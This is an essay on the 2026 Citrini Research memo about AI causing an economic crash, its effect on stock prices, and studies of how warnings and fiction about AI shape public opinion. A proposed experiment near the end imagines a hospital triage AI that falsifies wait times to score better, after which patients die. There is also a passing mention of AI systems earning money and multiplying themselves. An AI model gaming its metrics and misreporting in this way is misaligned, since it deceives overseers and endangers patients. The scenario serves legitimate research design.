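Citrini Research, a small American firm that sells investment research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday 22 February. Its founder, James van Geelen, developed the memo from an idea by Alap Shah, a technology investor. The memo imitates a report to clients, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on two years of economic collapse. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction," and the last lines remind readers that it is still February 2026 and the damage hasn't begun.

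Unlike Kokotajlo's team, van Geelen and Shah didn't offer their story as their best guess. Van Geelen later gave it a probability of 10% to 15%, according to Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a written summary of a Bloomberg podcast. The memo also names real companies, whereas *AI 2027* invented its main ones. Citrini wrote headlines about ServiceNow and Mastercard, credited them to Bloomberg, and printed ticker symbols beside some of the names. The memo includes real events too, such as investors buying the software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, but Zendesk's default in 2027 is invented.

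### How the memo gets from software to a crash

The story starts with AI coding tools that let a competent developer copy the main functions of a mid-priced business program in weeks. Companies threaten to build their own programs, so software firms have to cut prices. ServiceNow, which sells programs for managing office work, charges for each user, so a customer that dismisses 15% of its workers also cancels 15% of its licences. In October 2026 ServiceNow cuts 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on more AI, and other companies with large office payrolls do the same.

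Falling sales would normally make companies spend less on technology, but Citrini argues that they would have reason to keep spending on AI because it replaces a larger cost. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI spending has quadrupled, but its total bill has fallen by $15 million.

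The lost wages then reduce other companies' sales. According to the memo, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs but account for about 75% of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut this spending by 3% to 4%. One product manager loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Companies that sell to people like her lose revenue and cut more jobs to protect their profits. Citrini uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

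Meanwhile, AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins middlemen such as DoorDash and American Express. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and the losses reach life insurers that had invested their customers' savings in those loans. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and the stock market crashes in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak. Citrini argues that an ordinary recession eventually corrects itself, but this one has "no natural brake" because companies spend the savings from each round of layoffs on better AI.

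### Monday 23 February

On the next trading day the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Several companies in the memo fell much further. The broadcaster KQ2 gave figures for some of the largest falls:

| Company | Fall that day | In the memo? | Other possible causes |
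|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.15% | No | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| KKR | 8.89% | Yes | Trouble at another private credit firm |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Tariffs, general fear of AI |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | Tariffs, general fear of AI |

IBM's fall, its worst since 2000, is the weakest evidence for the memo's influence because, on the same Monday, Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, describe the memo, Anthropic's announcement and the writer Nassim Taleb's warning about software bankruptcies as arriving one after another.

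Other bad news had nothing to do with the memo. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's tariffs, and he responded with a new global tariff. Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 24, 2026* (2026) reports that he then raised it from 10% to 15%, and that an Anthropic tool for finding software flaws had hurt cybersecurity companies. According to *Stock Market Update*, from the financial news service Briefing.com, KKR and Blackstone had already fallen the week before, after the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, another private credit firm, was restricting withdrawals.

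Investors were also afraid of AI before the memo. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did on the 23rd, as investors sold companies that AI might harm. Choe (2026) reported this fall in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, nine days before Citrini published the memo. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet on Monday the 23rd the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, as Sosnick (2026) noted with some surprise in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. The story may have taken a few hours to spread, but Monday's other news could also have contributed to the fall.

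DoorDash's fall is the easiest to link to the memo, which has a long passage about how AI would destroy the company's business. Neither COBOL nor private credit has much to do with food delivery. The card companies' falls are weaker evidence. In the memo, American Express suffers most and Visa recovers sooner than Mastercard. At midday on the 23rd, American Express was down 8%, Mastercard nearly 4% and Visa 3%. *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed these falls to fears that white-collar job losses would reduce spending on travel, entertainment and luxuries, which is close to Citrini's argument. But investors already worried about well-paid jobs might have sold American Express first without reading the memo.

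*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compared the share price movements of 31 companies with those of a group of large software firms. Eight companies that sell services for old computer systems, including IBM, fell about 6.4% more than that group between 23 and 25 February. The paper links this to Anthropic's announcements and treats the 24th as the main date. But the difference over the 24th and 25th was only 0.9%, so nearly all of it arose on the 23rd. The memo, the tariffs and the COBOL news all reached the market that day, and the study can't separate their effects. Its sample also includes American Express and Capital One, which the memo names, and its comparison group includes ServiceNow.

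Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction." That cautious wording seems about right, since the memo probably explains much of DoorDash's fall and an unknown part of the wider market's fall.

### Selling on a story without believing it

The market strategist Michael O'Rourke told Vlastelica and Ford that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which by his account sent thousands of Americans fleeing from a Martian invasion. Krugman argues that both audiences were already anxious. But the people who fled thought they were hearing the news, while the memo's readers could see that it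 was set two years in the future and didn't need to believe it to sell.

Suppose a share in a delivery company is worth $100 if the business survives and $30 if AI agents wipe out its profits. An investor who gives the bad outcome a 5% chance values the share at 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $30, or $96.50. After reading the memo, she raises that chance to 15%, and her valuation falls to 0.85 × $100 + 0.15 × $30, or $89.50. The drop is about 7%, close to what DoorDash lost. In a survey she would still say that the memo probably won't come true, but it makes sense for her to sell at any price above $89.50.

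A second trader thinks the memo is nonsense and still values the share at $96.50. But he sees a 60% chance that enough people like her will sell to bring tomorrow's price down to $89.50, and a 40% chance that it will stay at $96.50. The price he expects tomorrow is 0.6 × $89.50 + 0.4 × $96.50, or $92.30. If he can sell today for $96 and buy the share back tomorrow, he expects to make $3.70. His sale also helps cause the fall he predicted. The Financial Times made a similar point in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), which described a situation where blog posts now move the stock market, "or at least where people think that they do."

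In the memo, the S&P 500 ends up at about 5,000, 28% below its real level on the Friday before publication. By the same arithmetic, even if the memo caused all of Monday's 1% fall, investors would have needed to raise their estimate of the chance of that outcome by less than four percentage points. An investor who had never considered such a crisis and adopted van Geelen's own estimate of 10% to 15% would have had reason to value the market roughly 3% to 4% lower.

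None of this shows that investors' new estimates were better than their old ones. Krugman wrote that the memo contained no new facts, and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated an outcome as more likely when a story gave a cause for it. The memo could have had that effect on people thinking about DoorDash. Readers might still have learned from its reasoning, for example that ServiceNow sells fewer licences when its customers lay people off.

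If traders were mostly guessing about each other, prices should have recovered once the scare passed. According to the Odd Lots summary, the market did rally after the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, but the rally, like the fall, could have had many causes.

### Does the loop work?

Krugman was willing to believe that AI might destroy DoorDash, but not that this would cause a general slump. He argued that if AI makes some things much cheaper, people who still have their jobs can afford more, and their extra spending makes up for what the losers cut. He could think of no case in which technological change had caused an economic crisis while it was under way. He allowed that a slump could happen if the losers owed so much that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence that they did. Much of the memo's second half is about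 such debts, including private credit and $13 trillion of home loans. Krugman didn't discuss that part, and he said the memo didn't stress the replacement of workers, although layoffs drive the loop it describes.

*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), the Citadel Securities rebuttal, opens with a parody of the memo: "The year is 2026. The unemployment rate just printed 4.28%." Job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and the share of people using AI at work every day was steady. Flight argued that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because companies take time to reorganise.

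He also argued that a boom in output without a boom in spending violates an accounting identity. Total output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises while consumers cut back, something else has to rise. The memo has AI companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion on data centres each quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. That is about the level Citadel Securities (2026) gives for all AI investment in early 2026, or 2% of the economy. Consumption is 70% of the economy, so a 3% fall would reduce spending by about $680 billion, and AI investment would have to double to fill the gap. The objection therefore weakens the idea of "Ghost GDP," but not the memo's later recession, in which measured output does fall.

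Flight's other natural limit is the price of computing. If companies replace millions of office workers, demand for chips and electricity will rise, and beyond some price a person becomes cheaper than a machine. The memo claims that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of the $180,000 product manager. She costs $15,000 a month, so the agent would have to become 75 times as expensive to match her cost. If the true cost of having AI do her whole job is closer to a few thousand dollars a month, a much smaller price rise would make her the cheaper option.

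*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) supports one part of Citrini's argument, that companies can each make a sensible decision and all end up worse off. Suppose ten firms each employ a worker for $200 and could replace her with AI for $100, and that she spends $150 of her wages on the ten firms' products. A firm that replaces its worker saves $100 and loses only $15 in sales, because her spending was spread across all ten firms. If all ten replace their workers, each saves $100 and loses $150 in sales. But the model's basic version assumes that the owners spend none of what they gain. If they spent $60 of each $100 on the same products, each firm's lost sales would fall to $90, and all ten would come out ahead. Flight makes this point about profits in general, noting that owners can spend or reinvest them and governments can tax them.

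Governments could also break the loop. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models the memo's spiral economically and finds that rapid adoption of AI could cause a drop in demand on the scale of a crisis. In the model, the spiral limits itself if AI creates enough new work for people, and large enough payments to households, made quickly enough, could cancel the drop completely. Citrini's story depends on politicians quarrelling for too long. According to the memo, the government accepted deficits of 15% during the Covid pandemic, but everybody then expected the emergency to end.

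The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, collected further objections. Zvi called the memo "excellent speculative fiction" and argued that prices would fall as fast as wages. He also thought that AI capable of everything in the story would be close to superintelligence, which would make the mortgage market a minor concern. The economist Marco Annunziata thought investors feared the opposite, that AI would bring in money too slowly to justify companies' spending on it.

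### The authors' replies, and rival stories

Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had known that stocks would react. According to Oninvest, he described it as the starting point for a fall among already worried investors, and admitted that his firm's own model portfolio wasn't set up for a financial crisis. On the podcast, he and Shah defended the memo as a way to give investors a pessimistic case to think about, and argued that it mattered even if the change took five to seven years. That concedes a good deal to Flight, since a slower change would give governments and workers more time to adapt.

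They replied to the argument about slow adoption by pointing to how fast AI was improving. According to the summary, the time agents worked alone on complex tasks had grown in two years from two minutes to between eight and sixteen hours. This is evidence about what AI can do, but Flight's argument was about how quickly companies would use it.

Outside the memo, Shah made a forecast in his own name. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that he predicted AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5% within 18 months, and suggested that governments tax windfall gains from AI. By the memo's ratio, a 5% fall would cut discretionary spending by 7.5% to 10%.

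Other writers answered the memo with fictional reports of their own. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied the memo's subtitle and most of its preface, and promised the "same premise, same rigor, opposite conclusion." Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) criticized the idea of "Ghost GDP." Bloch granted that the pessimistic case was internally consistent, but a consistent story can still rest on a wrong assumption. If the same premise can lead to either a boom or a crash, a fictional report can't settle which to expect, and readers have to look at what each writer assumed about where the savings from AI would go.

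### The story and the rest of 2026

The memo describes a boom for most of 2026, with record profits, the S&P 500 near 8,000 and the Nasdaq past 30,000 by October. The early part of the story is therefore hard to tell apart from an optimist's forecast, and real good news that year did little to refute the memo.

The Nasdaq did reach a record in October, but at roughly 27,600. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, to about 12% below that record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about how companies would finance their spending on AI and whether it would pay off. This looks more like Annunziata's fear than Citrini's, because in the memo the companies that build AI's infrastructure keep prospering while the rest of the economy suffers.

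The memo's account of software has more support. In July IBM issued a profit warning, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it appeared to confirm that AI was displacing traditional software. The warning resembles the memo's ServiceNow episode, though it came three months earlier than in the memo and at a company the memo never mentions. It also makes selling IBM shares in February look more reasonable, even if the sellers were reacting to news about COBOL.

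The steps that would turn a bad year for software into a general crisis come later. In the memo, new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about when Shah's 18 months end.

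## Experiments that compare stories, articles and simulations

Citrini described its memo as a scenario in the preface, and some readers probably sold shares anyway. Share prices can't show whether that label made a difference, because everyone who opened the memo saw it. Psychologists have tested labels more directly by giving people identical texts and changing only what they are told about where the text came from.

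### Fact, fiction and fake

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had people read "Murder at the Mall," a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They told some readers that it was fact and others that it was fiction. People who became more absorbed in the story agreed more with the beliefs it suggested, but the label generally made no difference to absorption or belief. Calling the story a dream made no difference either, but that test divided 274 readers among three labels, so it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

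In another experiment, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with the story's message. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs than a correlation between the two would be. In a smaller experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* similarly reports that 152 students tended to rate a story as more realistic if it had absorbed them. As in Hall's discussion groups, either absorption or perceived realism could be the cause of the other.

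Labeling a text as fact or fiction may affect how people read it without changing what they conclude. In *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. The students seemed to examine the "real" speech more critically, but the label didn't change how much the speech persuaded them. In *Amazing but true*, however, readers relied more on factual stories to update their ideas of reality, and they preferred stories that were presented as non-fiction but read like fiction. *AI 2027*, a sincere forecast written like a thriller, comes close to that combination.

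In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar added a third label, "fake", for an invented story that its author has at some point passed off as true. They introduced the same story to different readers as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and gave a fourth group an unrelated story. The story persuaded readers under all three labels. It was less persuasive as a fake than as fiction, apparently because readers were less absorbed in it. The gap between non-fiction and fake was wider among people who enjoy thinking hard. The study had only about 46 people per group (186 in total), so the finer comparisons are uncertain. A 2013 post on OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction, concluded from the study that even novelists should be honest.

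For people who warn about AI, this suggests that inventing an event does a warning little harm, but pretending that the event happened does some. Citrini's made-up headlines don't count as fakes, because Citrini disclosed at the top of the memo that they were invented. If campaigners released staged footage of a drone attack as a leak, it would count as a fake once a journalist traced it, though some viewers would probably still believe its message.

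However, label experiments use stories that readers can imagine having already happened. Writers about the future cannot honestly label something set in 2029 "fact," so they have to choose between "fiction" and "forecast," and none of these experiments compared those two labels. A forecast label might work like the fact label on the speech, making people check the reasoning without making them more likely to accept it, but this is only a guess.

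There is good evidence that a story nobody could mistake for news can still affect political opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested the effects of dystopian stories, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. Across three experiments, these stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. Both findings should worry campaigners, because they show that a story's political effects can differ from the ones people expect.

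### One victim or a statistic

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues compared short stories about an individual victim of AI with versions that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The stories covered risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. ChatGPT drafted both versions of each story, and the researchers edited them for consistency. The 1,794 participants, in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

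Concern rose after every story, though some of the increase could come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, and there readers of the individual stories ended up 0.06 points more concerned than readers of the statistics. The range of uncertainty runs from almost zero to about 0.12, so the effect is probably real but very small.

Ward and colleagues also asked how vivid the stories were and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference, and the sense of control for none of it. (One chart's caption gives the opposite result for vividness, presumably by mistake, since the statistics agree with the main text.) But the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about the individual stories could have raised both vividness and concern.

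The most compelling story was about an individual victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only invented story; the others came from news reports. Either the invention or the danger could explain the result, since a nerve agent is much more frightening than a mistake by facial recognition software. To find out whether invention helped, the researchers would have needed to compare a real case and an invented case of the same danger.

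Their practical advice goes beyond the experiment. They suggest dropping a thought experiment in which somebody asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and instead describing how AI systems could earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions. The second example is easier to picture, but it has no victim, and they tested neither.

### Before and after an article, a video or a talk

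The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran two rounds of tests on real news items about AI. In the first, in December 2022, it surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, divided into ten groups of 50 that each saw one item. On average, people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% before seeing the item and 20.3% afterwards. Videos raised the estimate by about 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

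There was no control group, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The videos and articles also came from different outlets and made different arguments, which weakens the comparison of formats.

The second round, with 350 Americans in April 2023, makes the advantage of video look less certain. It included a video and an article from Fox News. The video raised the estimated chance of extinction by about 8 points and the article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more, by 0.9 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. With about 50 people in each group, neither difference is strong evidence that one format works better.

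Concern rose after all seven items in that round, most after those from *The Economist* and CNN. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the outlets that did best, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But the outlet's reputation can't be the whole explanation, because a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the estimated chance of extinction by 11 points, while one in the same magazine by two other writers raised it by about 4.

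The Observatory also asked people to name three things that could wipe out humanity. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% named AI in the first round and 12.3% in the second, after the release of ChatGPT. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%, and some of it may come from leaving out Dutch respondents. Although almost everyone knows of the Terminator, about nine in ten people in each round didn't name AI.

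*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a similar test with a live audience. Nate Soares, co-author of the book with the story about Sable, gave a talk at Harvard, followed by a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, they asked the audience how likely it was that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, if companies went ahead mostly unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

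Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Ten experts are too few to prove anything, but across the whole audience, the more people already knew, the less they moved. All of them had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they resemble the people who attend such events rather than the general public. The man trying to persuade them was also an author of the study.

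### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Emily Bender and other critics argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, along with the opening lines of the articles. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

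The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This result is fairly consistent. The effects on opinions about present harms were not:

| Experiment | People | Effect of extinction headlines on opinions about present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 | AI seemed more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a 5-point scale) |
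| May 2024 | 3,000 | Their impact seemed smaller (down 0.42 on a 10-point scale), just short of significance after correction for the number of tests |
| June 2024 | 4,800 | No significant change after correction |

The article's title is therefore slightly too confident. In one experiment out of three, there was a nearly statistically significant drop in how serious people thought present harms would be. The largest experiment didn't find the same drop, so it may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi's wording in the results section, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is about right. Participants consistently rated present harms as more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

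But a rating scale lets people worry about everything without having to choose, while the critics are concerned with things in short supply, such as newspaper space, research money and government ministers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also much weaker exposure than watching *Slaughterbots* or a two-hour documentary.

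### Content and wording

Gary Marcus objected that *AI 2027* described machines in emotional, human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, offer some evidence about whether that matters. They took explanatory articles about chatbots and recommendation systems and produced two versions of each. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading one of the versions, 718 people answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and several other subjects.

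Hou and colleagues found that human-like language made almost no difference, but they note that they tested only a single reading and that people who see this language every day for years might respond differently. Young and Carpenter got much the same result when they compared "killer robots" with a neutral term.

Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The researchers calculated that their answers were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had not. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the fear most people would associate with the Terminator.

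The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, and asked everyone in the same order. The second set may have invited gloomier answers, which would look like an effect of the articles. The result about society is more solid because the question was identical both times, though it too compares the same people before and after, without a control group. The researchers included these articles mainly to check that their method could detect a change of opinion at all.

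### Writing yourself into the future

Most warnings show what might happen to somebody else, but in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write about a future event as if it were happening to them. A participant answers some questions about their life, and the program uses the answers to write the opening of a story. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

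The researchers tried this with two scenarios, neither about AI risk. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the scenario was that the participant needs a specialist doctor and has to wait 14 months because the government has cut training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, an attack on satellites disrupts an ordinary day. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and the other used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the As-If group scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

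| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made satellites and science funding feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed people's policy views much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because opinions on science funding had already settled. The news media had covered it about 30 times as much as satellites in the previous two years, and people's politics better predicted their answers about it. If they are right, a similar program warning about AI would probably have an effect nearer the smaller one, since AI is so often in the news. In the first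 experiment, people who knew little about science funding changed their views noticeably, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. The newcomers at Harvard also changed the most.

The first comparison isn't quite fair to ready-made stories. The science funding story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it differed from the As-If version in events and mood as well as format. The satellite story, which came from a NATO workshop, was a better match because it also described how an attack would disrupt daily life.

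Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants whether the scenario, if it happened to them, would play out as it did in their story. The average answer was favourable. The question is useful, but it doesn't measure whether people expect the event to happen, since a person could say yes and still think nobody will ever attack a satellite.

The written comments are more informative about realism than the ratings. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, in 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms. One participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." In the science funding experiment, the 14-month wait was one of the most praised features and one of the most criticised. It helped some people picture the problem and gave others a specific claim to reject, much as the instant ice age did in *The Day After Tomorrow*. Nevertheless, the experiment with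 more complaints about plausibility had the larger effect on policy views, so a minority of doubters didn't stop the program from working overall.

Some participants became so involved in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. This problem accounted for about 13% of the complaints in the first experiment. Any warning that follows Ward's advice and concentrates on one person carries the same risk. A viewer may feel sorry for the victim but have no opinion about who should have prevented the harm.

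### Letters that stirred feeling but not action

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, also used AI to personalise a warning, with less success. They gave American parents information about two versions of 2050, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't. About a third of the parents read it as a plain report. The others read it as an AI-written letter, written as if from either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, whose name and age they had supplied.

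Parents who read a letter felt more empathy with people living in 2050, by about half a point or a little more, but they did not support climate policies more than readers of the report did. At the end, the researchers gave everyone 50 cents and invited them to donate it to a tree-planting charity. Letter readers were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate, a difference that could be due to chance. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger.

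The letters may also have made people less hopeful. On a seven-point scale, people who read the stranger's letter rated the good future 0.42 points less likely than people who read the report did, and those who read the child's letter rated it 0.30 points less likely. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of the future, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. This left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so letter readers seem to have given up more often, which undermines the random assignment. If those who continued were more interested in the subject, the comparison would favour the letters, yet the letters still had no effect on policy views.

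It is hard to say why the As-If Machine did better. Its participants wrote the story themselves, while the parents only read one. Most Americans also have firmer opinions about climate change than about satellites. The parents' letters were compared with a report containing the same information, whereas one of the As-If comparison groups learned nothing about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test whether participants acted on their new opinions, so their program might also have failed the 50-cent test.

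### What the experiments didn't measure

All six online studies of AI warnings and personalised futures recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Ashkinaze and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 earlier studies with a 98% approval rating. Such people read carefully because they want to be paid, and several of the studies excluded anyone who failed a comprehension or attention test. Someone who comes across *Slaughterbots* on YouTube can close it after ten seconds, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of a warning. They may also understate it in another way, because participants don't discuss the film with colleagues afterwards.

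Participants read anything from a few headlines to several pages, and the researchers measured the effects almost immediately. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. The attention that *The Day After* attracted faded within weeks, but *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, by Appel and Richter, found that a story's influence on readers' beliefs grew over two weeks. Readers were less certain of their beliefs right after reading, but had regained their certainty by the end of that period. Measuring only on the day could therefore miss part of fiction's effect.

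Nearly all the outcomes were answers to opinion questions. The main exception, apart from the 50 cents, was whether people signed a petition on responsible AI. Hoes and Gilardi recorded this, though their article focuses on the ratings.

The biggest gap concerns realism, which people argue about whenever somebody makes a film about AI:

| Study | Subject | Closest question to realism |
|---|---|---|
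| Ward and colleagues | AI | How vivid the story was |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI | How likely AI is to cause extinction |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI | How likely various outcomes are within ten years |
| Hou and colleagues | AI | None about the articles |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Science funding, satellites | Whether the event would play out as in the participant's story |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Climate | Whether the letter seemed realistic, and how likely each future was |

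Some of the four studies about AI measured vividness or probability, but none measured whether people thought the text itself was realistic. The two studies that did measure realism weren't about AI. So researchers know that some warnings about AI raise concern, but not whether realistic ones raise it more.

Part of the difficulty is that the technology in these warnings doesn't exist yet. People have trouble predicting their own reactions, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that researchers may also describe the technology incorrectly and that society may change before it arrives. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, which is not how nanotechnology turned out. The Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, a change that researchers could not have anticipated in earlier surveys.

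More lifelike simulations can help participants to predict their reactions, but they don't solve the other two problems. Rahwan and colleagues rank the methods from a written description, through pictures and virtual reality, to physical settings such as the mock Mars bases where volunteers live in isolation. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss while researchers watched through cameras and made its decisions. A written description is the cheapest method but leaves the most to the imagination, and some participants fill the gaps with science fiction they have seen. In a study of AI warnings, for example, they might picture the Terminator. But an elaborate simulation can push people towards the researchers' own idea of the future.

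They therefore advise researchers to pick technology that exists at least as a small prototype and has moderate effects that appear quickly. For AI, that means narrow uses such as self-driving cars or systems that decide which patients doctors see first. They think it is very hard to design experiments around AI's most sweeping consequences. This makes the method poorly suited to studying how best to warn people about extinction.

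### The missing experiment

A good test would tell the same AI scenario in every format and ask people how realistic they found it. A narrow, near-term danger would suit this test best, for the reasons Rahwan and colleagues give. Suppose that in 2029 a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The system scores better when it records short waits, so it starts recording waits as shorter than they were. Two patients die before a nurse notices the false records.

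| Version | How it presents the events |
|---|---|
| Short film | Actors play the nurse and a patient's family in 2029 |
| Documentary | Real doctors and engineers explain on camera how this could happen |
| Scenario forecast | A dated text sets out the events, with the authors' reasons |
| Article | A plain report describes the risk, without characters |
| Simulation | Participants act as the night manager and decide whether to trust the records |
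| Unrelated film | Nothing about AI |

This design cannot include dramatised fact, which requires an event that has already happened. Researchers could test it separately by telling one real incident as a drama, a documentary and an article.

Each version should take about ten minutes and include the same facts. Several teams should make each kind of version, and the versions should cover more than one danger. Otherwise a film could beat an article just because it was better made, which was a problem in the study of the two films about Rwanda. To supply the missing comparison between fiction and forecast labels, the researchers could also tell one group of the forecast's readers that a novelist wrote it and another group that a forecaster did. Neither statement would be a lie if a novelist and a forecaster wrote it together.

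People should first say, in their own words, whether anything seemed hard to believe, because Busselle and Bilandzic warn that asking for a realism rating prompts people to look for faults. They would then separately rate the pictures or writing, the consistency of the story and the plausibility of its events, and say whether they think anything like it has already happened.

Participants should then answer two questions about probability. In how many futures out of 100 will events at a hospital unfold as they do in the story? In how many will an AI system's false records contribute to a patient's death in any way? The second number can't sensibly be lower than the first, so anyone who gives a lower one has made the error that Tversky and Kahneman described. If more people make this error after the film than after the article, the film has made the danger vivid but led viewers to think less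 clearly about it.

A panel of hospital safety specialists and AI engineers should answer the same two questions beforehand. Every study so far could show which warning raised concern, but not whether it raised concern to a sensible level or beyond it. The specialists will disagree, but probably much less than experts disagree about human extinction, which is another reason to start with a hospital.

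Researchers could also ask participants to divide a fixed sum between this danger, present harms such as biased software, and problems unrelated to AI. Unlike rating scales, this would force participants to weigh one concern against another. Researchers could also give each participant a small payment to keep or donate to a patient safety charity. They could then repeat the main questions two weeks later.

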